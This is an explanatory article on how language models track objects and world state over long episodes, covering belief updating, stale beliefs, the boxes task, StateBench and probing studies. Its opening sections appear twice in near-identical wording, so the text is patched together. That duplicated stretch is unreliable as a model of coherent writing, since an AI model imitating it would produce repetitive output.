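# How reliably language models track object locations and world state over long interactive episodes

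## What tracking a world requires

State tracking means working out the current state of things from their starting state and the changes since, as a person does when following a card trick. Large language models increasingly have to do this because people use them as agents. An agent reads a description of its surroundings, chooses an action, reads what happened and chooses again, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. If it loses track of where objects are, it can search the same cupboard twice while tidying a simulated house, or let a player in a story draw a sword they dropped an hour ago.

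The *world state* is the full set of facts true in an environment at one moment, such as where each object is and whether each door is open. An *episode* is one continuous run of observations and actions, from the start to success, failure or a step limit. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for long inputs, defines state tracking as applying a sequence of transformations, in order, to a starting state and reporting the resulting state. Each transformation is easy, such as swapping two cups when a ball is hidden under one of them. The task is hard because there are many transformations, one missed swap can make the answer wrong, and the list of swaps doesn't include the ball's final position.

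### Seeing only part of the world

Unlike in the cup game, where everyone sees every swap, an agent in a house misses some changes. People move things while it is in another room, and a closed drawer looks the same full or empty. This is called *partial observability*, meaning the agent sees only part of the world.

The classic treatment is older than language models. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, imagine a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. It may be nearly sure that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. Storing only the likelier floor would throw away the most useful thing the robot has, namely the fact that it is unsure and should go and read a sign. So they represent the robot's *belief* as a probability for every possible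 world state, and update it after each action a and observation o:

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, T is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ when the agent does a, and O is the probability of then observing o. The results are scaled to add up to 1. T also accounts for other people's actions, so a correct belief should become less certain over time, even without new observations. Suppose there is a 5% chance each hour that someone takes the keys out of a drawer, and that nobody puts them back. After ten hours away, the agent should be only about 60% confident that the keys are still there.

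Language-model agents seldom do this arithmetic. They usually keep a transcript of everything they did and saw, and the model infers the current state from it. "Belief" then means only the state the model infers. Some agents do write explicit notes, but *Belief Memory* (2026) criticizes existing memory systems for storing conclusions from noisy evidence as fact, and *Agent-BRACE* (2026) similarly criticizes text summaries that keep a single best guess. A typical note, such as "Keys: drawer 2", omits when and how the agent learned where the keys were.

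### The keys

A small episode shows what goes missing. Ana and Ben share a house with the agent.

| Step | Event | True location | Agent's evidence | Justified belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent sees keys on a table | Table | Direct sight | Table |
| 2 | It puts them in drawer 2 | Drawer 2 | Its own action | Drawer 2 |
| 3 | It leaves | Drawer 2 | Nothing new | Drawer 2, less surely as time passes |
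| 4 | Ana moves them to a bowl, unseen by the agent | Bowl | Nothing new | Drawer 2, less surely as time passes |
| 5 | The agent returns and finds drawer 2 empty | Bowl | An empty drawer | Somewhere else, place unknown |
| 6 | Ben says he saw them in the bowl | Bowl | Ben's word | Probably the bowl |
| 7 | Ana moves them to a coat pocket, unseen | Coat pocket | Nothing new | Probably the bowl |
| 8 | Someone asks the agent where they are | Coat pocket | Nothing new | Probably the bowl, on Ben's word, unchecked |

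At the end, the evidence available to the agent best supports the answer "the bowl", but the keys are in the coat pocket. The agent made no mistake in answering "the bowl", and "the coat pocket" would have been right only by luck, so an episode like this is awkward to score.

From step 3 on, the agent holds a *stale belief* about the drawer, one that was correct when formed but that a later change may have made false. Its evidence does not distinguish step 3 from step 4, or step 6 from step 7. The agent cannot learn of Ana's moves by reasoning over the transcript; it needs a new observation or someone's report. Finding the drawer empty is such an observation (*negative evidence*), and it should shift probability from drawer 2 to the places the agent has not checked.

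An agent that opens the empty drawer and carries on as if the keys were inside has failed in a different way, and this failure is avoidable. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong et al., 2026) studied it in ALFWorld, a set of household chores played through text. An agent would read that a knife lay on the countertop and then reason that it still needed to find a knife. The study collected 100 such cases, asked the model yes-or-no questions at three moments, and measured how strongly it favored each answer. Before acting, the model favored neither answer. After acting, but before reading the result, it firmly favored the wrong one, and reading the result changed this only slightly. Adding a description of the true state to the transcript reversed the preference, and the agents succeeded more often. The trained agents were built on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-3B, so large models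 may make this error at a different rate.

A model can also recognize that a belief is outdated and still act on it. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave GPT-4o, by then an old model, a grid of 64 squares, each either safe ice or a deadly hole, with a written note on every square. They then changed some squares, which made about 14% of the notes false. When asked which notes conflicted with the current grid, GPT-4o did well if it read that grid as text. But when it had to cross the grid, it died in 74.4% of episodes with all the notes and 28.0% with none, even though it was given the current grid in both cases. Deleting the notes it had flagged lowered the death rate to 31.6%. *STALE* (2026), a test of assistants' memories of their users, reports the same gap between recognizing an outdated memory and applying the new one.

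Outdated beliefs can also be measured by counting the actions that reflect them. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes which commands work partway through a task. After the change, Qwen 3.6 27B issued 3.67 commands per task that no longer worked, and Gemini 3.5 Flash issued 0.93. Adding a persistent memory, which preserves old errors as well as facts, lowered both figures but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76.

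### Three jobs that share a name

The right answer about the keys depends on the model's task, and tests of "state tracking" often mix different tasks.

When a model is given the table's full list of events, including Ana's moves, the only correct answer is the coat pocket. This task is *reading a record of changes*. Nothing is hidden, so a wrong answer is a processing error. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B as they read about objects going in and out of boxes. It found that the models collected the relevant statements only once the question made clear which box mattered, rather than keeping a running tally as they read.

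*Acting in a world while changing it* makes the model the agent. If it is unsure where an object is, "probably the bowl" is now the right answer, and looking in the bowl is better. Kaelbling and colleagues' framework does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since nearly every action does some of both. This makes results harder to interpret, because an agent can fail a household task through poor tracking, a bad plan or a command in the wrong format, and can succeed despite terrible tracking by searching every cupboard again.

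The remaining job is *keeping the world's records for others*, as a game master does. Here the model simulates the house. It has to keep the keys in the coat pocket while Ben still believes they are in the bowl, and when Ben reaches into the bowl, it has to report that the bowl is empty. Often the model's earlier text is the only record to check it against, and prose is an incomplete record. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, point out that many different states can produce the same sentence. "Ana put the keys away" fits a drawer and a pocket equally well. A model that never settled where the keys were may later put them in the drawer in one passage and in the pocket in another. One remedy, which they tried on a game of their own, is to turn the written rules into a program that stores the state explicitly.

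I would not expect a score on one of these jobs to say much about another.

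## What tracking a world requires

State tracking means working out how things stand now from how they started and what has changed since. People do it when they follow a card trick or remember which suitcase holds the passports. Large language models increasingly have to do it too, because people use them as agents. The model reads a description of its surroundings, chooses an action, reads what happened and chooses again, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. An agent that tidies a simulated house or runs a story for human players has to keep track of where objects are. Otherwise it searches the same cupboard twice, or lets a player draw a sword they dropped in a river an hour ago.

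The *world state* is the full set of facts true in an environment at one moment, such as where each object is and whether each door is open. An *episode* is one continuous run of observations and actions, from the start to success, failure or a step limit. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for long inputs, formally defines state tracking as taking a starting state, applying a sequence of transformations in order, and reporting the resulting state. Each transformation is easy, such as swapping two cups, but there are many of them, and one missed swap can make the answer wrong. The answer also appears nowhere in the text, as when a list of cup swaps doesn't include the ball's final position.

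### Seeing only part of the world

In the cup game everyone sees every swap, but in a house people move things while the agent is in another room, and a closed drawer looks the same full or empty. This is called *partial observability*, which means the agent sees only part of the world, so it misses some changes.

The classic treatment is older than language models. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, imagine a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. It may be nearly sure that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. Storing only the likelier floor would throw away something the robot needs, namely the fact that it is unsure and should perhaps go and read a sign. So they represent the robot's *belief* as a probability for every possible world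 state, and update it after each action a and observation o:

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, T is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ when the agent does a, and O is the probability of then observing o. The results are rescaled to add up to 1. T also accounts for what other people do, so the agent should become less certain over time even when it observes nothing new. Suppose the agent leaves keys in a drawer, where each hour there is a 5% chance that someone takes them, and nobody puts them back. After ten hours away, the agent should be only about 60% confident that the keys are still there.

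Language-model agents rarely do this arithmetic. In a common design, the agent keeps a transcript of its actions and observations, and the model must infer the current state from it. "Belief" here means whatever the agent takes the world state to be, with no claim about an inner life. Some agents write explicit notes, but *Belief Memory* (2026) criticizes existing memory systems for storing conclusions from noisy evidence as fact, and *Agent-BRACE* (2026) similarly criticizes text summaries that keep only a single best guess. For example, the note "Keys: drawer 2" omits when and how the agent learned this.

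### The keys

A small episode shows why that matters. Ana and Ben share a house with the agent.

| Step | Event | True location | Agent's evidence | Justified belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent sees keys on a table | Table | Direct sight | Table |
| 2 | It puts them in drawer 2 | Drawer 2 | Its own action | Drawer 2 |
| 3 | It leaves | Drawer 2 | Nothing new | Drawer 2, less surely as time passes |
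| 4 | Ana moves them to a bowl, unseen by the agent | Bowl | Nothing new | Drawer 2, less surely as time passes |
| 5 | The agent returns and finds drawer 2 empty | Bowl | An empty drawer | Somewhere else, place unknown |
| 6 | Ben says he saw them in the bowl | Bowl | Ben's word | Probably the bowl |
| 7 | Ana moves them to a coat pocket, unseen | Coat pocket | Nothing new | Probably the bowl |
| 8 | Someone asks the agent where they are | Coat pocket | Nothing new | Probably the bowl, on Ben's word, unchecked |

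At the end of the episode, the evidence best supports the answer that the keys are in the bowl, but they are actually in the coat pocket. An agent that answers "the bowl" is wrong even though it has made no mistake. Episodes like this are awkward to score because the correct answer, "the coat pocket", would be a lucky guess.

After the agent leaves the room, it holds a *stale belief* about the drawer, meaning one that was correct when formed but may no longer be. Its evidence is the same at step 3 as at step 4, and the same at step 6 as at step 7. The agent therefore can't discover Ana's moves by reasoning over the transcript; it needs a new observation or someone's report. Finding the drawer empty is such an observation (*negative evidence*), and it should lead the agent to shift probability from drawer 2 to the places it has not checked.

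An agent that opens the empty drawer and carries on as if the keys were inside makes a different, avoidable error. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong et al., 2026) studied this error in ALFWorld, a set of household chores played through text. For example, an agent would read that a knife was on the countertop and then reason that it still needed to find one. In 100 such cases, the researchers asked the model yes-or-no questions at three points and measured how strongly it favored each answer. Before acting, it favored neither answer strongly. After acting but before reading the result, it strongly favored the wrong answer, and reading the result changed this only slightly. When the researchers added a description of the true state to the transcript, the model favored the right answer instead, and the agents succeeded more often. The study's trained agents were built on two small models,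 Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-3B, so the finding may not apply to large ones.

A model that spots an outdated belief may also fail to act on the correction. *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) gave GPT-4o, by then an old model, a grid of 64 squares, nearly all of them either safe ice or a deadly hole, with a written note on every square. Some squares were then changed, which made about 14% of the notes false. GPT-4o was good at identifying which notes conflicted with the current grid when it was asked directly and read the grid as text. But when it had to cross the grid with all the notes, it died in 74.4% of episodes, compared with 28.0% without notes, even though it was shown the current grid in both cases. Deleting the notes that the model itself had flagged reduced deaths to 31.6%. *STALE* (2026), a test of assistants' memories of their users, reports the same gap between recognizing an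 outdated memory and applying the new one.

Outdated beliefs also show up in behavior. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) includes tasks in which commands that used to work stop working. Qwen 3.6 27B issued 3.67 of these dead commands per task, and Gemini 3.5 Flash issued 0.93. A persistent memory lowered both figures but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76, perhaps because memory can preserve outdated facts too.

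### Three jobs that share a name

The right answer about the keys depends on the model's task, and tests of "state tracking" often mix different tasks.

The table's full list of events, including Ana's moves, is enough to establish that the answer is the coat pocket. A model given that list only has to do one job, *reading a record of changes*, so a wrong answer is a processing error. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B as the models read about objects going in and out of boxes. The models combined the relevant statements only once the question made clear which box mattered, and the study found no running tally kept during reading.

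*Acting in a world while changing it* makes the model the agent. Now "probably the bowl" is the right answer, and going to look in the bowl is even better. The framework of Kaelbling and colleagues does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since in general every action does some of both. This makes results harder to interpret. An agent can fail a household task because of poor tracking, a bad plan or a command in the wrong format. It can also succeed despite terrible tracking by searching every cupboard again.

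The remaining job is to keep track of the world for others, as a game master does. The model has to remember that the keys are in the coat pocket while Ben believes they are in the bowl, and when Ben reaches into the bowl, it has to report that the bowl is empty. Often the only record to check the model against is what it wrote earlier, and prose is an incomplete record. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal et al., 2026) points out that many different states can produce similar sentences. "Ana put the keys away" fits both a drawer and a pocket, and a model that never decided between them may later place the keys in the drawer at one point and in the pocket at another. One remedy, which the paper tries on a game of its own, is to turn the written rules into a program that stores the state explicitly.

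### Why length matters

Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of making each update to its picture of the world correctly, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. The chance that it makes 100 updates without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calculates how many steps a model can take before its chance of a flawless run falls to a given level, s. If each step succeeds with probability p, that number is about ln(s)/ln(p). The chance falls to 50% after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after about 693 steps at 99.9%. This improvement would barely show on a short test, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

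The assumption that errors are never corrected fails when the agent can look again. If it opens the drawer and sees the keys, that corrects any earlier mistake about where they are. If it last saw them ten updates ago, its belief depends only on those ten updates, and all ten succeed about 90% of the time. The 37% is also the chance of a perfect record of everything, which most questions don't require. An agent that is wrong about the mug can still answer a question about the keys correctly. Alaswad and colleagues use the same exponential decay to argue that language models are unstable over long tasks. Their argument is strongest for a model with no outside check and much weaker for an agent that can open the drawer.

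It is also doubtful that errors are independent, and real reliability can be lower than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. When models answered without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B had made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues then planted wrong totals in the earlier turns. The more they planted, the more often the models erred at turn 100, and this happened in larger models too. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. A running total is only a proxy for the locations of many objects, but it is plausible that mistakes in an agent's transcript can also lead it to make more.

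### Having a fact in the text and using it

A model's *context* is the text available to it when it produces its next output, and its *context window* is the most text it can take in at once. Both are measured in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT 5.6 Sol's window at 1.05 million tokens, more than enough for the King James Old Testament, and Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives 1 million for that model. An episode of 500 rounds at 200 tokens a round needs 100,000 tokens, about a tenth of either window. For models like these, running out of room is no longer the obvious explanation when an agent loses track of an object.

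A model may also fail to use a fact that is in its context window. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found them less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), all 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, including Llama 3.3 70B and GLM 4.5 Air, were less accurate at the longer length, with a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. Anthropic says models have an "attention budget" that every added token depletes.

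Perhaps only some of the added tokens make retrieval harder, though. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in filler and asked for the code. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed almost perfect up to 32,000 tokens. When the filler was made of similar sentences, some giving the river a different code, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and beyond. On inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, five models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters were at least 97% accurate when there was no rival code and 25% to 52% accurate when there was at least one. Liu attributes the drop to near-copies of the right sentence taking a share of the fixed amount of attention that a model spreads over its input.

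This matters for moving objects because each move adds a rival statement about where the object is. After the keys move, "the keys are in drawer 2" and "the keys are in the bowl" both stay in the transcript. The parallel is imperfect, since Liu's rival codes came with no rule for choosing between them, whereas in an episode the later statement is normally the correct one. The models were also tiny, and Liu found that some kinds of padding do hurt performance on exam-style questions. Still, the number of times the keys have moved may matter more than the number of unrelated events in between.

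Large models now find isolated facts very well, but tracking a world requires more than that. Yen and colleagues tested GPT 5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on inputs of 512,000 tokens. The models scored close to the ceiling on finding a stated fact. They often did no better than random guessing on a cup-swapping task with 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and a question about one table. A short program could easily solve this task, but the instructions forbade using code. The researchers wanted to know what models can track unaided, since much of what happens in the world isn't recorded as a list of swaps. In one run at a shorter length, a Qwen 3.5 model tried to work through the swaps one by one in writing and reached its output limit at swap 817.

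## Following a written list of moves: the boxes task and StateBench

Reading a record of changes is the easiest of the three jobs to test, because a short program can compute the right answer. This lets researchers vary one thing at a time, such as the number or kind of moves, and see where models start to fail.

### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster (2023) introduced the best-known test of this kind in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. A text describes seven boxes, each holding up to three ordinary objects. Up to 12 operations follow, each of which puts objects into a box, removes them or moves them to another box. The model must then complete a sentence such as "Box 3 contains". An answer is correct only if it lists every object in the box and nothing else.

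The table sets out an example with six operations, which the researchers included in their instructions to the models.

| Box | At the start | What happens | At the end | Operations on this box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Car | Car goes out, plane goes in | Plane | 2 |
| 1 | Cross | Nothing | Cross | 0 |
| 2 | Bag, machine | Map arrives from Box 6 | Bag, machine, map | 1 |
| 3 | Paper, string | Both go out, coat goes in | Coat | 2 |
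| 4 | Bill | Bill goes out | Nothing | 1 |
| 5 | Apple, cash, glass | Nothing | Apple, cash, glass | 0 |
| 6 | Bottle, map | Map leaves for Box 2 | Bottle | 1 |

No operation involves Boxes 1 and 5, so a model can get them right by copying the starting description. A model that did this for all seven boxes would score two out of seven here, and usually more on a shorter list of operations, without tracking anything.

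This problem had already made one result look better than it was. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas gave language models a description of seven beakers of colored liquid and instructions for pouring and draining them. They then trained a classifier to read each beaker's contents from a model's internal activity, and it was right about three-quarters of the time. Kim and Schuster reanalyzed the results and found that 87.6% of the cases were trivial, because either the beaker was in its starting state or a single instruction, such as "drain the fourth beaker", was enough to determine its contents. The classifier got 86.8% of the trivial cases right and 3.1% of the others.

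In their own test, Kim and Schuster therefore left out any instruction that simply empties a box. They also reported accuracy separately for each number of operations on the box in question. Of the models they compared, only GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) consistently beat a baseline that guessed among the objects mentioned alongside the box. After seven operations on a box, GPT-3.5 still listed its contents correctly more than a quarter of the time. Two Flan-T5 models, with 250 million and 3 billion parameters, mostly repeated the starting description.

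Those scores are now out of date, but the reason for splitting them still applies. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) gave the same task to Llama 7B in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*. The model was correct on 97.9% of untouched boxes and 4.3% of the rest, so its overall average of 28.7% is far from its accuracy on either group.

### Code, stories and human readers

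GPT-3.5 had trained on a lot of code, while GPT-3, which did poorly, had trained mainly on ordinary text. Kim and Schuster suspected that this explained the difference. Programs are full of variables whose values change, and a model that loses track of them will predict the next line badly. But OpenAI had published little about how it trained either model, so testing the idea required models with better-documented training.

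Kim and colleagues compared existing models with versions that developers had trained further on code. On boxes that at least one operation had touched, Code Llama beat Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-Coder beat DeepSeek at 7 billion. The gains were small for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and for Gemma 8B. Extra training on mathematics made little difference. Llemma 34B scored 47.9% on touched boxes, against 45.5% for the Code Llama model it was built on. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama with additional training to follow instructions, reached 64.9%. The code models had also trained for longer, on 500 billion extra tokens in Code Llama's case, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of code.

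It is also unclear how much the boxes task resembles ordinary reading, since most people would want a pen and paper for it. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) instead uses short stories about someone tidying a room. In one, Mia puts a pen in a box, then notices a coin in a drawer. She moves the coin to a basket, finds a wallet there, and puts the wallet in the box with the pen. The question is where the coin is at the end.

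The researchers recruited 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. When people typed their own answers, their accuracy fell from 87.2% on stories with one object in one place to 65.0% on stories with three objects and three places. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no clear difference. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to perfect throughout. Even Pythia 410M, a model with 410 million parameters, matched human accuracy when the researchers tested whether it assigned a higher probability to a continuation consistent with the story than to an inconsistent one. Replacing the objects with invented words such as "rint", or with absurd ones such as a volcano, changed the models' accuracy by at most three percentage points, so they were evidently not relying on where such objects usually go.

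Results on the boxes task had suggested that tracking requires billions of parameters and a great deal of code in the training data, but the stories are easier in several ways. A model only has to say where one object is, not list everything in a box, and random guessing gets half of the two-way choices right. In the examples that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the answer is also always the last place the story gives for that object. People read the stories under time pressure, while a model has every word available as it answers, so the human comparison needs some care. Pythia's training data included some code, so the study doesn't show whether code is necessary.

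### Looking back instead of keeping a tally

A model can apply the rule "take the last place mentioned" without following the story in order. Tang and colleagues found no running tally inside the models they examined, and they worked out in some detail what the models do on the boxes task instead.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises that list through a stack of layers. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to read facts from these numbers at the last word before the answer, which is the "the" in "Box 1 contains the". One set of probes was trained to identify which box each object was in. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes were right less than 30% of the time about objects that the text had mentioned. Another set was trained only to determine whether an object was in the box that the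 question was about. These were right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Just before the answer, the model therefore encoded the contents of the box in question well, but apparently not those of the other six boxes.

The model could still have worked out Box 1's contents step by step, applying one operation in each group of layers. If so, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. The researchers looked for this sequence and didn't find it. The model seemed to gather all the relevant statements at once. Probes can miss information stored in a more complicated form, but the researchers also intervened in the models' processing, and the way the models handle individual operations is also consistent with gathering the statements at once.

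When an operation puts a watch in Box 1, the model attaches information about the watch's position in the text to that mention of the box. If the question is about Box 1, the model looks back to earlier mentions of Box 1, retrieves the positions attached to them, and copies the words at those positions. It handles the starting description in much the same way, but with partly different components.

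The model handles removal more crudely, by marking the removed object's own word, which makes it less likely to name the object in any answer, whichever box the question is about. A move combines the two mechanisms, with a removal mark on the object and a new address at the destination. In the original test, the mark's effect on answers about other boxes usually causes no errors, because each object exists only once. If the jar has left Box 2 and nobody has put it elsewhere, it isn't in any other box either.

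Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which this shortcut would fail. They wrote 300 examples of each and counted how often the model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Two objects with one name | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
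| An object that comes back | Take the peach out of Box 1, then put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the removal mark inside the model restored the missing hat or pill in 59% to 74% of the failures, which is good evidence that the mark caused those failures. It restored the peach less often (24% in the smaller model and 50% in the larger), probably because the model must also determine which operation came later.

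Removing a hat from a box that doesn't contain it is arguably a trick, but objects with the same name are common, since most kitchens have more than one mug. An agent with this weakness could be told that someone has taken a mug from the sink and lose track of the one on the shelf. Llama-3.1-70B made all three errors less often than CodeLlama-13B, and both models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. Newer models may no longer have the problem, but the original boxes task wouldn't show whether they do.

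### Four kinds of change

In the boxes task, a model can find an object by looking back for statements about it, because every operation names the objects it moves. This would be much harder with an instruction like "swap the contents of Boxes 2 and 6". If the map were in Box 2, the swap would move it without mentioning it, and the model would find only outdated statements about the map.

*StateBench*, a set of tests that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2026, separates these cases. The accompanying paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), divides state tracking into four levels according to what a change can refer to. Mathematical names are in brackets.

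| Level | In a program | With objects | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once (r-trivial) | x = 4, for good | "The key is in the drawer", and it stays there | The first statement about the key |
| Overwrite (aperiodic) | x = 4, later x = 2 | "The key is now in the drawer" | The latest statement about the key |
| Self-reference (soluble) | x = x + 5 | "Move the key one drawer to the right", returning to the first drawer after the last | The last definite location and every shift since |
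| Reference to another variable (general finite) | Swap x and y | "Swap the contents of the two boxes" | A chain of changes, many of which never mention the key |

By this classification, the standard boxes task is an overwrite task, because the last operation that names an object determines where it is. The tidying stories and most of what an agent does in a house are also overwrite tasks. The hardest level arises when someone empties one drawer into another or puts the scissors wherever the tape was.

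Mathematically, each change is a function that takes one world state and returns another. Applying a list of changes composes these functions, and state tracking means finding the single function equivalent to the whole list. At the overwrite level, every change x has some number n for which doing x n times has the same effect as doing it n + 1 times, so further repeats make no difference. For example, putting the key in the drawer twice has the same effect as putting it there once. Swapping two boxes doesn't have this property, because the contents change places again with every swap.

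A theorem that Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 separates the two upper levels. It states that any finite system of changes breaks down into a few types of simple parts, somewhat as a whole number breaks down into primes. Some parts are switches that a new value resets, and some are counters that return to zero. Self-reference requires only switches and counters. But if five or more objects can change places freely, the system also contains a part that no combination of switches and counters can reproduce.

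To compare the levels fairly, Ai2 first generated problems that mix swaps with ordinary overwrites. It then made easier versions by replacing each swap with an increment, a plain new value, or the variable's original value. All versions have the same number of variables, with changes in the same places, and the lists contain up to 64,000 changes.

The kinds of problem differ greatly in how much of the list matters. In the median write-once or overwrite problem, altering a variable's value could affect the final result at 8% of steps, compared with about 75% in the two harder kinds. A model can therefore misread most of an overwrite problem and still answer correctly, while nearly any mistake in a chain of swaps may spoil the answer. Short Python programs from CruxEval, an existing test of code understanding, were split between the extremes. In many of them almost no step mattered, and in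 many others almost every step did, much as in the harder problems.

### What transformers and recurrent models can follow

A transformer looks back over the whole text at each token. A *recurrent* model carries a memory of fixed size and updates it as it processes the text, which in theory makes it better suited to tracking. The StateBench paper proves results about both kinds of model when they answer without written reasoning. Transformers with realistic numerical precision probably can't learn even all overwrite problems in a way that extends to any length. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, an idealized transformer, whose precision increases with the length of the text, can handle every level up to self-reference but none beyond it. One version of a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet can express all four levels.

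A model design that can express a solution may still not learn it, so the researchers trained models of 275 million parameters on lists of 8 to 256 changes and tested them on lists of up to 64,000. The recurrent models solved the first three levels perfectly at every length. They learned swaps at the lengths they had trained on, but even the better version kept working only up to about ten times those lengths. The transformers learned write-once and overwrite problems at the trained lengths but did worse on longer lists. They didn't fully learn swaps at any length.

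General-purpose models did worse than these specialized models. Two Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters, one a transformer and one a hybrid of both designs, scored about 90% on overwrite problems, and their scores fell as the lists grew. On problems with swaps, they scored at chance at every length.

The most relevant results for today's agents come from Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released in September 2026. These models did well on write-once and overwrite problems. On self-reference and swap problems, their accuracy declined as the input got longer and fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Chance was close to zero because the models had to write out the final state instead of choosing from five options. Even 64,000 tokens is a small fraction of the million-token windows that some current models offer.

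Yen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with quite different material. Besides the cup-swapping game, LEAPS includes piles of coins that grow, shrink and change places, and a simulated market in which the model must calculate how many shares a new order would trade and at what price. Frontier models often did no better than simple baselines on these two tasks as well. Other tasks use real software projects. In one, the model receives some files and a long series of edits, and must reproduce a few lines as they stand after the last edit. In another, it must find two consecutive edits that appear in the wrong order.

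An agent running on a recent frontier model should therefore be fairly dependable at following a long list of plainly worded moves, but it may fail on a much shorter list in which objects swap places.

### The same problem in different words

StateBench presents each problem in six ways. One scatters sentences such as "One of the special magic numbers for crimson is: 1829661" through unrelated prose, like RULER, a popular test of finding facts in long texts. Another uses spreadsheet edits such as "Enter 8 in cell A1." The others use program code, painted cubes, colored lights and people walking between rooms. The underlying changes are identical, so a model that had mastered the task would score the same on all six.

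The models that Ai2 tested for format effects did better in some formats than in others. Small models were close to perfect on write-once problems in the RULER style and close to chance on the same problems written as spreadsheet edits. Models with 7 billion parameters also handled long lists better in the RULER style. The scores above for general-purpose models such as Olmo 3 are each model's best result from the six formats, so they are optimistic for anyone whose data look more like the spreadsheet.

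The small models in that comparison were Ai2's own. An AI agent reran part of the experiment on three publicly available models and posted the results in November 2026. The rerun used 76 write-once problems with five possible answers each, so guessing would score 20%.

| Model | RULER-style prose | Program code | Spreadsheet edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 85% | 76% | 25% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 97% | 93% | 42% |
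| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The smallest model solved 47 of the 76 problems as prose but not as spreadsheet edits, and the reverse was true of only one. Length can't explain this, because the prose versions were about twice as long. Difficulty with tracking can't explain it either, because solving a write-once problem requires only the first value each variable received. Evidently, whether these models could find a fact depended on the kind of sentence that stated it.

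The replication is small and covers only the easiest level, three of the formats and texts of up to 3,000 tokens. Its models are also tiny, and the gap between prose and spreadsheet shrank from 60 percentage points in the smallest to 12 in the largest, so it may be negligible in a frontier model. But for small models, a low score on a state-tracking test may reflect unfamiliar wording, and a comparison between two models could come out differently in another format. Drożdż and Heilbron found a related effect in OLMo 2. Training the models to follow instructions raised their scores by up to 52 points when they had to answer a question, but didn't help when the researchers only compared the likelihood of two continuations. Apparently the models could already track the objects, and the training taught them to answer questions about them.

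### Working through a chain of swaps

If looking back for an object's name doesn't work on swaps, a model needs another method. Li, Guo and Andreas studied this in 2025 with transformers trained specifically to combine *permutations*, which are rearrangements such as swaps. As Drożdż and Heilbron describe the result, these models had learned a parallel procedure called an associative scan. It works because two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to one. The model can combine adjacent swaps in pairs, then combine the results in the same way until one rearrangement remains. This takes three rounds for eight swaps and ten for a thousand.

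So transformers can learn real state tracking. Tang and colleagues think the models they studied didn't use it because there is little need for it in the boxes task, where the operations name the objects and the answer is already somewhere in the text. Each round of the procedure needs its own layers, and a model has a fixed number, so a long enough list will need more than the model has.

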